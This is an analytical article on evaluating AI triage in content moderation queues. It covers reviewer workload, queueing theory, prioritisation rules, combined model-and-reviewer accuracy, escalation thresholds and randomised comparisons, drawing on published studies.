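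These hours are easy to overlook because other teams often work them. The quality budget may cover audits, and appeals may go through a separate queue, so a dashboard for the main review queue would show the saving without subtracting those hours. Duplicated work can also go unrecorded. Reddit introduced live activity indicators for its moderators partly because two of them could act on the same report without knowing it.

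The remaining work may also be harder to bear. In the example, hard cases take up 41% of reviewers' time without triage and 78% with it. If the platform cuts its reviewing hours in line with the workload, each reviewer goes from 16 hard cases an hour to 31, because fewer people review the same number of hard cases, with fewer easy cases in between. If the hard cases are graphic, each person's exposure nearly doubles.

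Meta describes this change in the mix as an advantage. It says its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them trivial or clearly harmless, and can now focus more on severe, viral and complex content. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) also reports that automation is reducing routine moderation while complex, high-consequence work grows in importance. Both may be right about where human judgement is most useful, but neither observation shows how many of these cases one person can review in a day.

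*Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) treats workload and moderators' well-being as objectives alongside efficiency. It cites research that links growing workloads to worse well-being and describes burnout among volunteer moderators. A platform could track hard or graphic cases per reviewer per shift, along with sick leave and staff turnover. It could also subtract recovery time from the time saved. If reviewers needed ten extra minutes away from the queue for every hour of handling, that would take another 8 hours a day in the example and reduce the net saving to 24%.

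### Little's law and the nearly full queue

Handling time is usually a small part of a post's wait. The rest is time in the queue, which depends on how many cases are ahead. Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, connects the two:

average number of cases waiting = average arrival rate × average waiting time

If 3,200 cases arrive each day and 1,600 are waiting on average, the average wait is half a day. The proof is to count the same waiting hours in two ways. Adding up the hours each case spends in the queue gives the number of cases times the average wait. Adding up the backlog over the whole period gives the average backlog times the length of the period. These totals must be equal, and dividing both by the length of the period gives the law that the average backlog equals the arrival rate times the average wait.

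*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law holds exactly over any finite period, regardless of the order in which cases are handled, and that it holds separately for each class of case. When there are cases in the queue at the start and end of the period, the arrivals must include those waiting at the start, and the waiting time must include the hours that cases still in the queue at the end have waited so far.

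An auditor can use Little's law to check a platform's figures without seeing individual cases. Suppose a platform reports 3,200 arrivals a day, an average backlog of 1,600 and a mean wait of two hours. With that arrival rate and wait, the backlog would average only about 270. The mean may exclude cases that expired, or the platform may start timing cases after it has counted them in the backlog.

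Little's law doesn't predict how long the wait will be, because that depends on how close reviewers are to full capacity. Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that they spend handling cases. For a single reviewer, a standard approximation is:

average wait ≈ average handling time × variability × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The variability term is larger when arrivals and handling times are more irregular. Waits are shorter with a team than with a single reviewer, but they also rise steeply as utilisation nears 100%. Suppose the example platform has 95 reviewer hours available each day.

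| Work arriving per day | Utilisation | Utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) |
|---|---|---|
| 91.7 hours | 96.5% | 27.5 |
| 86.7 hours | 91.2% | 10.4 |
| 81.7 hours | 86.0% | 6.1 |
| 48.3 hours | 50.9% | 1.0 |

Removing the first five hours of work, about 5% of the load, cuts the figure in the last column by 62%, because a queue can shrink only when reviewers have spare time. When 91.7 hours of work arrive each day, reviewers have 3.3 hours to spare, so a surge that adds ten hours of work takes three days to clear. With five fewer hours arriving each day, they have 8.3 hours to spare and clear the same surge in little more than a day.

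Makhijani and colleagues used the QUEST simulator to test a proposal to move one queue to reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. The move would have raised their work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, and utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. In the simulation, average turnaround rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds, so about 3% more work made cases take seven times as long. The figures date from 2021 and describe a small example, but the same calculation in reverse shows why a filter that removes even a little of the work can greatly shorten waiting times in a busy queue.

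A platform can't use the same saved hours both to shorten waits and to cut staff. If it cut the available hours from 95 to 50, utilisation would be 96.7%, slightly higher than before triage. If cases arrive at random, the formula above gives an average wait about 50% longer than before triage, mainly because each remaining case takes longer to handle. A report of reduced waiting times should therefore include any change in staffing over the same period.

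In some queues, more work arrives than reviewers can ever handle. Utilisation then stays near 100% even after triage removes much of it, and the saved hours let reviewers reach cases that would otherwise have expired. The share of cases that expire without review is a better measure of improvement in these queues than the average wait. Makhijani and colleagues cite overload, along with changes over time in arrivals and staffing at Facebook, as reasons for using simulation instead of standard queueing formulas.

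### Preventing more harm with the same hours

Reordering a queue can prevent harm without changing reviewer hours or decisions per hour. Suppose two violating posts are due for review an hour apart, and one gains 10,000 views an hour while the other gains 10. Reviewing the fast-spreading post first instead of second prevents a net 9,990 views.

Little's law can be used to estimate how much longer other cases wait when severe ones are moved forward. If all cases take about equally long to review, changing their order leaves the average wait unchanged. Suppose the 3,200 daily cases wait 12 hours on average, and the platform cuts the wait for the 160 most severe ones to one hour. The other 3,040 then wait about 35 minutes longer each. If review times differ, putting short cases first lowers the average wait, but it can do so without preventing more harm.

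Research on AI triage in radiology shows that the time saved by moving a case forward depends on the queue. The devices in this research move suspicious scans up the radiologist's reading list, which *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models as adding a priority class to the queue. A related tool predicts how much time is saved for patients who have the disease, based on the device's true and false positive rates, disease prevalence, arrival rate, reading time and the number of radiologists. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), the observed savings varied with the radiologists' workflow and were in line with the tool's predictions. Even an accurate model would save little time in a nearly empty queue, because there would be few cases to overtake.

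Meta lists severity, virality and likelihood of violation as its criteria for ordering reviews, but gives no weights. These criteria can conflict, so the weights matter, and the best compromise may depend on staffing. Makhijani and colleagues simulated three groups of queues, A, B and C, with most of the valuable reviews in A and C. They defined a review's value by the bad experiences it prevents relative to its cost. They compared working through A, then B, then C with giving 60% of reviews to A and C together and 40% to B. The strict order produced more value when there were few reviewers, but the percentage split did better when there were more. A platform whose triage frees up reviewing time may therefore also need a new ordering rule.

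Another useful measure is the time reviewers spend on harmless cases. In *Prioritised Moderation for Online Advertising*, Gampa, Valsangkar and colleagues tested models that sort Amazon's ads into priority groups by severity. Compared with a simple rule based on policy weights and violation probabilities, their best classifier caught 5.0% more defective ads and cut the hours spent on harmless ones by 3.5%. A model trained to rank the groups cut those hours by 5.2% but caught only 4.2% more defective ads, so the choice between the two models depends on whether hours saved or violations caught matter more.

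*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* measures the cost of delay in views and compares three existing rules for ranking posts. LinkedIn has ranked posts by their probability of violating policy. Meta has multiplied that probability by the post's views in the latest period. The QUEST researchers considered multiplying the probability by the post's predicted remaining views.

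Both rules that use views can waste reviews on posts that are about to fade. In the paper's example, reviewers can handle one post per period, and each period brings one text post and one video. The text post gets 2 views a period for five periods. The video gets 3 views in its first period, and then, with equal probability, gets either no more views or 6 in each of the next four periods. The video has more views at first and more expected views in total (15 against 10), so both rules always choose it, and every text post gets its full 10 views without being reviewed.

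The reviewer does better to leave each new video for one period and review it only if it takes off. When the previous video has faded, they can review the new text post instead. Each video then accounts for 3 views, and half of the text posts account for 10, so the average is 8 views per period instead of 10, with the same number of reviews.

The paper's practical rule builds in this option to wait:

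priority = probability of violating × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, counted only up to a cap)

The cap represents the value of a review, measured in views. If a post takes off later, the system can still use a review to stop it, so its priority today need not reflect all the views it would get if it were never reviewed. Suppose one post has a 1% chance of getting a million more views and will otherwise get none, while another will certainly get 6,000 more. Without a cap, the first post has more expected views, at 10,000. With a cap of 50,000, it counts for only 500, so the system prioritizes the second post if the two are otherwise alike. A cap of zero gives Meta's rule, and a very high cap gives something close to the rule based on remaining views.

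The researchers simulated the rules with daily view counts from 14,041 YouTube videos and let reviewers handle 1% to 20% of the posts in the queue. The new rule reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rules. Alternatively, it could match either of the two view-based rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. The researchers call this a saving in reviewer hours, but the saving in hours would be smaller if the posts that the new rule moves forward take longer to review.

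The size of the gain in a real queue is uncertain. The view counts were real, but the researchers drew each video's probability of violating at random between 0 and 1, so about half the videos were violations. They also assumed that violating posts spread in the same way as others, which may be wrong for content designed to provoke. The advantage persisted when they distorted the probabilities, though it was weaker in a simulation of online ads. Two of the four authors work at Meta, which sponsored the research. To test the rule on its own queue, a platform would need to count the views of violating posts that reviewers never reached, as the simulation did. Otherwise, a rule could leave such posts up indefinitely and still show very few views before action.

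## Scoring the model and the reviewers as one system

Faster handling is useful only if the decisions are still right. In a triaged queue, the model makes some decisions and people make the rest. Scoring the two separately can mislead, because reviewers can correct the model's mistakes only on the items it sends them.

Suppose a platform has enough reviewers to check 10% of its cases and is choosing between two models. The first is right on 92% of cases when it works alone, and would have been wrong on 40% of the cases it sends to reviewers. The second is right on 94%, but would have been wrong on only 15% of the cases it sends. If reviewers never err, the first system gets 96% of its decisions right and the second 95.5%, so the less accurate model is the better choice for triage.

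### Collaborative accuracy and review efficiency

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed two measures that capture this difference. Both assume an "oracle", a reviewer who is always right. Oracle-model collaborative accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly when the oracle decides the reviewed cases and the model decides the others. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed cases that the model would have got wrong.

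The two are linked by simple arithmetic. Before any review, the system is exactly as accurate as the model. Review then changes the outcome only where the model was wrong, because the oracle agrees with it everywhere else. The share of all cases that review corrects is therefore the reviewed share times the review efficiency:

system accuracy = model accuracy + reviewed share × review efficiency

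For the first model above, this gives 92% + 10% × 40% = 96%. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 800 errors and sends 1,000 cases to review, including 400 of the errors. A random selection of 1,000 cases would have contained about 80 errors, and accuracy would have been 92.8%. If the 1,000 cases had included all 800 errors, efficiency would have been 80% and accuracy 100%.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which comments a model sends to reviewers. The first, which they describe as widely used, sends the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The second sends the comments with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. They trained several versions of the language model BERT on Wikipedia discussion comments, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. A simulated oracle reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

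Reviewing the uncertain comments raised efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, it also improved the combined system more than any change of model did. Reviewing a comment that scores 0.99 helps less, because the comment is probably toxic and the model would usually have been right about it anyway.

The uncertainty rule's advantage in efficiency disappeared when reviewers could handle a larger share of comments. The models' errors were more often false alarms than missed violations, so reviewing the highest-scoring comments first eventually turned up more of those errors. The uncertainty rule still did better on the researchers' preferred measure, which covers all possible removal thresholds instead of just one.

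The comparison also assumes the model's decision stands whenever nobody reviews a case. On a platform that removes posts only with a reviewer's approval, an unreviewed violation stays up however high the model scores it, so high-scoring posts need review too. For such platforms, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest testing a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

### When reviewers make mistakes

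Real reviewers miss some of the model's errors and overturn some of its correct decisions. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors, among reviewed cases, that reviewers decide correctly. The wrongful override rate is the share of the model's correct decisions, among reviewed cases, that reviewers get wrong. The gain from review then becomes:

gain = reviewed share × [efficiency × catch rate − (1 − efficiency) × wrongful override rate]

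Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see and wrongly override 10% of the correct decisions. They then fix 280 of the 400 errors sent to review and spoil 60 of the 600 correct decisions. The net gain is 220 decisions in 10,000, which brings the system's accuracy to 94.2%. Reviewers' mistakes eliminate nearly half of the four-point gain predicted by the oracle formula.

Review can even make the system worse. The gain is positive only if

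efficiency > wrongful override rate ÷ (catch rate + wrongful override rate)

With these reviewers, the break-even point is 12.5%. A random tenth of the cases would have an efficiency of only 8%, and reviewing it would lower accuracy from 92% to about 91.6%. (Reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes on random cases, many of which are easy.)

A simpler way to calculate the same gain is to multiply the reviewed share by the difference between the reviewers' accuracy and the model's accuracy on the reviewed cases. Here the reviewers are right on 82% of those cases and the model on 60%, so the gain is 10% of 22 percentage points, or 2.2 points. To estimate the gain, an evaluator needs only blind reference labels for a sample of reviewed cases.

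The longer formula is still useful because it shows why a gain is small. If reviewers accept every label from the model, their catch rate and wrongful override rate are both zero, so the system stays at 92% accuracy and the platform has paid for 1,000 reviews that changed nothing. Milder deference can also lower both rates. If showing the label cut the catch rate to 40% and the wrongful override rate to 5%, accuracy would be 93.3%.

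An evaluator also cannot assume that the catch rate and the wrongful override rate stay fixed when the routing changes. A new routing rule might raise efficiency from 40% to 50% by sending harder cases to review. If the catch rate fell to 50% on those cases and wrongful overrides rose to 15%, accuracy would drop from 94.2% to about 93.8%, even though more of the model's errors were being reviewed.

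### Whether confidence picks out the errors

Review efficiency depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety datasets. Six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag each item, and Hu used the probability a model assigned to its answer as its confidence. Hu then set aside the items with the lowest confidence, as if for human review, and measured the error rate on the rest.

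The table converts those error rates into review efficiency and system accuracy, assuming again that reviewers never err.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Efficiency, 20% reviewed | System accuracy, 20% reviewed | System accuracy, 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 39% | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 36% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 48% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 44% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
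| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 45% | 76.8% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 59% | 65.4% | 83.4% |

Without human review, Gemma is 3.2 points more accurate than the smaller Qwen model. The gap shrinks to about one point when people review a fifth of the items, and it disappears when they review half.

Llama has the highest review efficiency, but the system that uses it performs worst. Llama is wrong on 46% of all items, so choosing items for review at random would give an efficiency of 46%, and its confidence scores raise that only to 59%. The larger Qwen model's scores raise efficiency from 14% to 39%. A platform that reports review efficiency should therefore also report the model's overall error rate.

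These are fairly small open models, older than the best now available, so the pattern is more informative than the levels.

Good calibration does not guarantee good routing. OLMo was one of the two best-calibrated models in the group, but after reviewers took the least confident half of its items, it was still wrong on 25% of the rest. Routing depends on whether the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which calibration does not measure.

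Hu also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's log-odds by a single constant. It cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it does not change the order of the scores, so a platform that always reviews the least confident 20% would send the same cases to reviewers.

The correction matters when a platform uses probability thresholds. Gemma's best constant was about 6.2, which lowers a 99% probability to 68%. Without the correction, a rule that automatically removes posts scored above 95% would remove many that should have gone to a reviewer. A platform would need to fit the constant on its own queue, because violations are usually much rarer there than in Hu's balanced test.

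### Setting thresholds by cost

Accuracy counts a missed death threat and a wrongly removed joke as one error each. To weigh them differently, and to include reviewers' time, an evaluator can calculate an expected cost:

expected cost = misses × cost per miss + false alarms × cost per false alarm + review minutes × cost per minute

In the earlier example of 10,000 reported posts, the model wrongly dismissed 30 violations, wrongly removed 20 harmless posts and sent 3,800 posts to review. As in that example, a miss counts as 50 reviews and a false alarm as 20. If each review takes a minute and the reviewers make no mistakes, the total is 1,500 + 400 + 3,800, or the equivalent of 5,700 reviews.

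Now suppose reviewers catch 80% of violations and clear 95% of harmless posts. They miss 58 of the 290 violations in their queue and remove about 176 of the 3,510 harmless posts. Those mistakes add about 6,400, more than the model's mistakes and the reviewers' time combined.

Reviewers' mistakes also move the thresholds. For a post that has probability p of violating the rules, the expected costs are:

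- leaving it up: 50p
- removing it: 20 × (1 − p)
- reviewing it: 1 + (0.20 × 50p) + 0.05 × 20 × (1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + 9p

Review is the cheapest option when p is between about 0.05 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.95 if reviewers were perfect. Under these costs, fairly ordinary human error can justify automatically removing posts that have a one-in-three chance of being harmless.

That conclusion is doubtful if reviewers can see the model's label, because deferring to it lowers their catch rate and makes review look less valuable relative to automation. Hiding the label might restore the catch rate at much lower cost. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate at every score, but they are probably less accurate on borderline posts.

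The choice of model also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Llama wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items in Hu's test, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts break the rules and the model decides everything alone. At its error rates, OLMo would raise about 93 false alarms and miss 27 violations, while the larger Qwen model would raise about 177 false alarms but miss only four violations. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo does better, with 120 errors against 181. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen does much better, with a weighted total of 220 against 364.

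The four guard models in the same test all had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 33%. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items. A platform that chose it for its low false-alarm rate would need another way to find harmful content outside those four types.

Error rates can also change with the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of 12 comparisons. Evaluators should therefore measure error rates again after any change to the prompt, even if the policy text stays the same.

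### When a language model should escalate

A platform can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of relying on one confidence score. *LLM Performance Predictors* tested this approach with nine language models on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The second model used the language model's probabilities for the possible answers and its stated confidence. When the second model predicted that an answer was too likely to be wrong, the system sent the case to a person.

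The language models could also answer that either the evidence or the policy definition was inconclusive. The researchers propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an inconclusive definition to update the policy. Another reviewer might not help if the rule is unclear. The researchers also found that asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without improving calibration, so they left step-by-step reasoning out of their main results.

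The clearest improvement was for GPT-4o mini on the text dataset. The best simple rule, based on the gap between the two most probable answers, escalated 331 of about 900 cases, while the trained predictor escalated 148. The test set contained 150 errors, and the published scores imply that the simple rule caught about 115 of them and the predictor about 105. Efficiency, the share of escalated cases that were errors, doubled from about 35% to about 70%, with a small loss in errors caught.

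The researchers set the cost of one review at 64% of the cost of one error. With perfect reviewers, escalation then saves money only if efficiency exceeds 64%. The predictor's efficiency is just above that threshold, while the simple rule costs more than having no review. With the reviewers from the earlier example, who catch 70% of errors and wrongly override 10% of correct decisions, even the predictor's escalations would cost more than they saved. If an error were 50 times as costly as a review, both the predictor and the simple rule would be well worth using.

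The paper reports a 71% reduction in cost compared with the simple rule, but its formula adds a penalty for each missed error and subtracts a credit for each caught one, which counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Counting it once gives a reduction of about 43%. The saving is only about 6% compared with trusting the language model on every case.

Fewer escalations are not necessarily an improvement, so an evaluator needs to know both how many cases were escalated and how many errors were caught. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the video dataset, escalations fell from 90 to 20, but the published figures imply that the share of errors caught also fell, from more than half to about a fifth. For Qwen3-14B on text, the predictor escalated more than twice as many cases as the simple rules and caught more than twice as many errors.

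### How limited capacity changes the threshold

So far, the cost of a review has included only the reviewer's time. When reviewers are fully occupied, each extra case also delays or displaces another, and the cost should include that loss. Suppose this raises the cost of a review from one unit to five. With perfect reviewers, and the same costs for misses and false alarms as before, the range of probabilities at which a case is worth reviewing shrinks from 0.02–0.95 to 0.10–0.75.

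Lykouris and Weng propose replacing fixed thresholds with a rule that makes this adjustment as the queue grows. For each type of post, they calculate the expected harm from leaving it up and the expected loss from removing it, and assume the platform would choose the smaller. They multiply the smaller figure by the time the post will stay in view to get the loss that a review could avoid. The system sends the post to review if this loss, scaled by a chosen weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting.

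For example, nine in ten posts of one type might each be worth 1 unit an hour to users, while the tenth does 8 units of harm an hour. Leaving a post of this type up loses 0.8 units an hour on average, and removing it loses 0.9. Half the posts of another type do 0.1 units of harm an hour, and the other half are worth 0.1, so either decision loses 0.05 on average. If both types stay in view for ten hours, a review could avoid a loss of 8 units for a post of the first type and 0.5 for one of the second. With a weight of one, the system would review a post of the first type whenever fewer than eight posts were waiting, and one of the second type only when none were. A rule based on average harm would put the second type first, because its average is zero.

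Lykouris and Weng compare their rule with an ideal one that has the same review capacity. In the worst case, relying only on the model or only on people falls short of the ideal by an amount that grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view. The shortfall of their rule grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on its shortfall would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

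These results assume that the system is given the distribution of harm within each type. When it has to learn this distribution, a second version of the rule also sends reviewers some posts because their labels would improve later decisions, and puts those posts at the front of the queue. It allows only one such post to wait at a time, to limit the reviewer time spent on learning. An evaluator should record which posts the system chose for this reason, because they may lower review efficiency now but improve the model later.

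### How much harm a given number of reviewers could prevent

On some platforms, the model only ranks posts and a person must approve every removal. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system for Twitter (now X) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three native speakers label each one. They then estimated how much engagement with hateful tweets a given number of reviewers could prevent in eight languages.

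On average across the languages, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and no model could reliably separate them from the rest. Every threshold either missed much of the hate or flagged many harmless tweets. GPT-5.1 found most of the hate, but with very low precision. The models were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

Staffing determines how far down the ranking reviewers can get:

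tweets reviewed per day = reviewers × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviews per tweet

Tonneau and colleagues ran a simulation that ranked tweets by their hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus their early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. They assumed that each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that each tweet gets three independent reviews, so each reviewer increases coverage by about 267 tweets a day. In a language with a million tweets a day, it would take 120 reviewers to cover the top 3.2%.

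The researchers used the moderator numbers that the company reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of those moderators worked on hate speech. This workforce would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures. Engagement would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 reviewers would achieve a high level of prevention in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

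At $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of this engagement would cost about 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue for all eight languages, or 1.3% for English alone. Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. Preventing engagement costs less because about two-thirds of hateful tweets had no early engagement, and reviewers can leave those until last. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate speech reflects how platforms allocate resources rather than the technical limits of moderation.

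Some of the simulation's assumptions make review look more effective than it would be. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure the engagement prevented. In practice, that engagement would already have happened by the time the system could use it for ranking, so reviewers could prevent only later engagement, which is harder to predict. The simulation also assumes that reviewers reach each selected tweet before more people see it, although a busy queue would delay them.

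It also assumes that reviewers recognise all the hate they see. If each of the three reviewers caught 70% of it and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would catch 78%, and the 24.5% reduction would fall to about 19%.

Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The researchers used publicly available models without further training, and a platform could probably rank tweets better with its own data. They also assumed three reviews per tweet, which they say is more than platforms typically use. With one review each, the same staff could cover three times as many tweets.

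The extra reviews would, however, reduce wrongful removals. In 10,000 tweets with the average rate of hate, the 320 top-scoring tweets would include about 15 hateful ones and 305 others. A single reviewer who caught 70% of the hate and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would remove about 10 hateful tweets and 31 that broke no hate-speech rule. A majority of three such reviewers would remove about 11 hateful tweets and 9 others, if their errors were unrelated. The real improvement would be smaller, because many of the top-scoring tweets were offensive without being hateful, and reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes on those. Even the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50.

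## Running a comparison that shows what triage changed

High accuracy in a triaged queue doesn't show that triage helped, because the reviewers might have done as well on their own. To find out what triage changed, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. A randomised comparison does this best, but several of the best-known published figures come from weaker methods.

### What else changes at launch

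The easiest comparison is between the months before a launch and the months after it, but a change in the mix of cases can look like an effect of triage. Suppose reviewers get 4% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones wrong. Before the launch, during an election, 15% of cases are hard and the overall error rate is 6.4%. Afterwards, only 10% are hard and the rate is 5.6%. The error rate has fallen by an eighth, although triage has not changed anyone's decisions.

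Changes in policy, staffing and reviewer experience can also improve results after triage launches. A clearer rule makes some hard cases easy. Reviewers who were new at the launch have had months of practice. If the platform has dropped its least accurate contractor, average accuracy rises even if no reviewer improves.

These changes often come together. In March, Meta (2026) said that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. That month it also announced changes to a policy definition and to how it measures prevalence. A comparison of Meta's figures from before and after March would mix the effects of all these changes.

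A similar queue without triage can help show what triage changed. If the error rate fell by 2 percentage points in the triaged queue and by 1.5 points in the other, triage may account for the half-point difference. This assumes that the two error rates would have changed by the same amount without triage.

### Choosing what to randomise

A randomised comparison assigns each case at random to triage or to the old process. Elections, policy changes and new staff then affect both groups (called arms) about equally.

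The platform should assign each case to an arm on arrival, before the model can close it, and count every case in the results. If it compared only the cases that reached reviewers, the triage arm would contain fewer easy ones, and triage would seem to slow reviewers down. The platform should also assign by post rather than by report, or two reports about the same post could end up in different arms.

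| Design | Best for measuring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise cases | Errors and handling time | Arms may share reviewers and a backlog |
| Randomise reviewers | Effects of labels on habits | Reviewers differ, which adds noise |
| Randomise whole queues | Waiting time and staffing | Few queues to compare |
| Keep an untriaged hold-out | Changes after launch | Few violations, so results come slowly |
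| Both arms decide the same cases | Accuracy | Only one decision can take effect |

Randomising reviewers gives less information than the number of decisions suggests, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A standard correction is:

effective sample = decisions ÷ [1 + (decisions per reviewer − 1) × correlation within reviewers]

If 40 reviewers make 500 decisions each, and decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the 20,000 decisions give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Much of this noise can be removed by having every reviewer alternate between weeks with and without triage, although habits from one week may carry over to the next. A platform with few queues can switch triage on and off in each queue in randomly chosen weeks, provided it lets the backlog clear before each switch.

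A hold-out is a small random share of cases that continue to bypass triage after launch. If a queue receives 10,000 cases a day and 5% are violations, a 2% hold-out contains about ten violations a day. Collecting 300 would take a month, but the platform would have a current comparison long after the original trial ended.

If accuracy is the only outcome being measured, the most efficient design has both arms decide the same cases. One arm uses triage, including any automatic decisions, and the other uses a reviewer working without it. Experts who see neither decision then supply the reference label. Because only one decision can take effect on the platform, this design cannot measure waiting times, appeals or views.

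### When one arm affects the other

Spillover occurs when the treatment of one arm changes the results of the other. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases a day, reviewing them all without triage takes 91.7 of the 95 available reviewer hours. If the platform triages a random half of the cases, the total falls to 70 hours. By the queueing approximation given earlier, the average wait drops by nearly 90% in both arms because they share the reviewers, so comparing the arms would show no effect of triage on waiting time.

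Comparing two arms that share a queue can also exaggerate the benefit of triage. Suppose each arm has 100 cases, 20 of them severe, and a single reviewer spends a minute on each case. Without triage, the average wait is about 100 minutes. If triage moves one arm's severe cases to the front, they wait about 10 minutes on average, while the other arm's severe cases wait about 110. The measured saving is 100 minutes. If triage covered both arms, all 40 severe cases would move to the front and wait about 20 minutes on average, so the real saving over no triage would be about 80 minutes.

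Giving each arm its own reviewers and backlog prevents both distortions, as long as both arms get the same reviewing hours per incoming case. It also stops reviewers from learning patterns in the model's labels in one arm and applying them in the other.

### How much accuracy the platform may lose

Triage can be worthwhile if it saves time without making decisions worse. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of accuracy that the platform will accept, and the evaluator should set it before seeing any results. Triage passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin.

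A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that reviewers catch as many violations with triage as without it. If they catch 80 of 100 violations without triage and 74 of 100 with it, the difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 6 percentage points to a loss of about 18.

With recall around 80%, a trial would need about 2,800 violations in each arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point loss in recall when there is none. At a base rate of 5%, that means 56,000 cases per arm. If both arms covered the same cases and their decisions differed on 10% of the violations, about 870 violations would be enough.

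The margin should reflect how serious errors are. If one missed violation counts as much as 50 reviews, as assumed earlier, then losing three points of recall on 500 violations means 15 more missed violations, which is equivalent to 750 reviews. A platform also needs separate margins for wrongful removals and for its most serious categories.

### Google's video-review experiment

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports a well-documented comparison from Google on live review work. The comparison tested whether a model's hints helped reviewers find violations in videos. Reviewers had to mark the offending segments and the exact policies those segments broke. They had limited time and often had to judge which parts of a video to watch.

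The researchers drew on 400 generalists and 150 experts, all of whom regularly reviewed live queues. The experts normally checked quality, had a better record and worked without fixed productivity targets. One expert and two generalists reviewed each video independently. The expert's decision was the reference label, and the researchers averaged the two generalists' scores.

The first of the two designs drew line graphs of the model's scores along the video's timeline for seven common policies, so that reviewers could jump to the peaks. The second placed ready-made segments on the timeline for reviewers to accept or reject, and covered 18 policies. The system chose a score threshold that found as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the suggested segments correct. It then ranked the segments by score and severity and showed only the top few.

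| Videos | Comparison | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | First design v. no hints | 3,456 | +9.82% | +1.37% |
| Live traffic | Both designs v. first alone | 2,914 | +9.97% | +5.64% |
| Only videos with hints | First design v. no hints | 3,319 | +4.24% | +3.64% |
| Only videos with hints | Both designs v. first alone | 682 | +7.02% | +14.30% |

These changes are relative, not in percentage points. A 9.82% rise would take precision from 60% to about 66%, or from 80% to about 88%. Deodhar and colleagues do not give the starting levels, so readers can't tell how accurate the reviewers became.

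They also give no confidence intervals. Live traffic contained very few violations. If 2% of the 3,456 videos broke the rules, that would be about 69 videos, and a 1.37% rise in recall would mean catching less than one extra violation. The evidence from videos with hints is stronger, because 13–20% of those broke the rules. On these videos, generalists' disagreement with the experts fell by 16% with the first design and by a further 32% when the researchers added the second.

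The gain in precision on live traffic is harder to explain. If the share of violations was the same in both conditions, generalists with the first design would have marked about 8% fewer live videos as violating. On videos with hints, the reduction was under 1%, so most of the change would have come from videos that displayed no hints. Reviewers may have treated the absence of a hint as a sign that a video was harmless, or the two conditions may have differed in some other way. Deodhar and colleagues do not explain how they assigned videos and reviewers to each condition.

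The second design also changed both the display and the number of policies it covered. For violence, where coverage grew from two policies to nine, recall rose by 35%. Some of the second design's advantage may therefore have come from more hints rather than better ones.

With the first design, review time fell by 14% for violating videos over 10 minutes long and by 20% for those over 30 minutes. Adding the second design raised review time by 3%, but reviewers marked exact segments in 9% more of the violating videos and submitted 24% more segments per video. Neither result shows how many hours would be saved across the whole queue. If violating videos took up 5% of all review time, cutting the time spent on each by 20% would save only 1% of the total.

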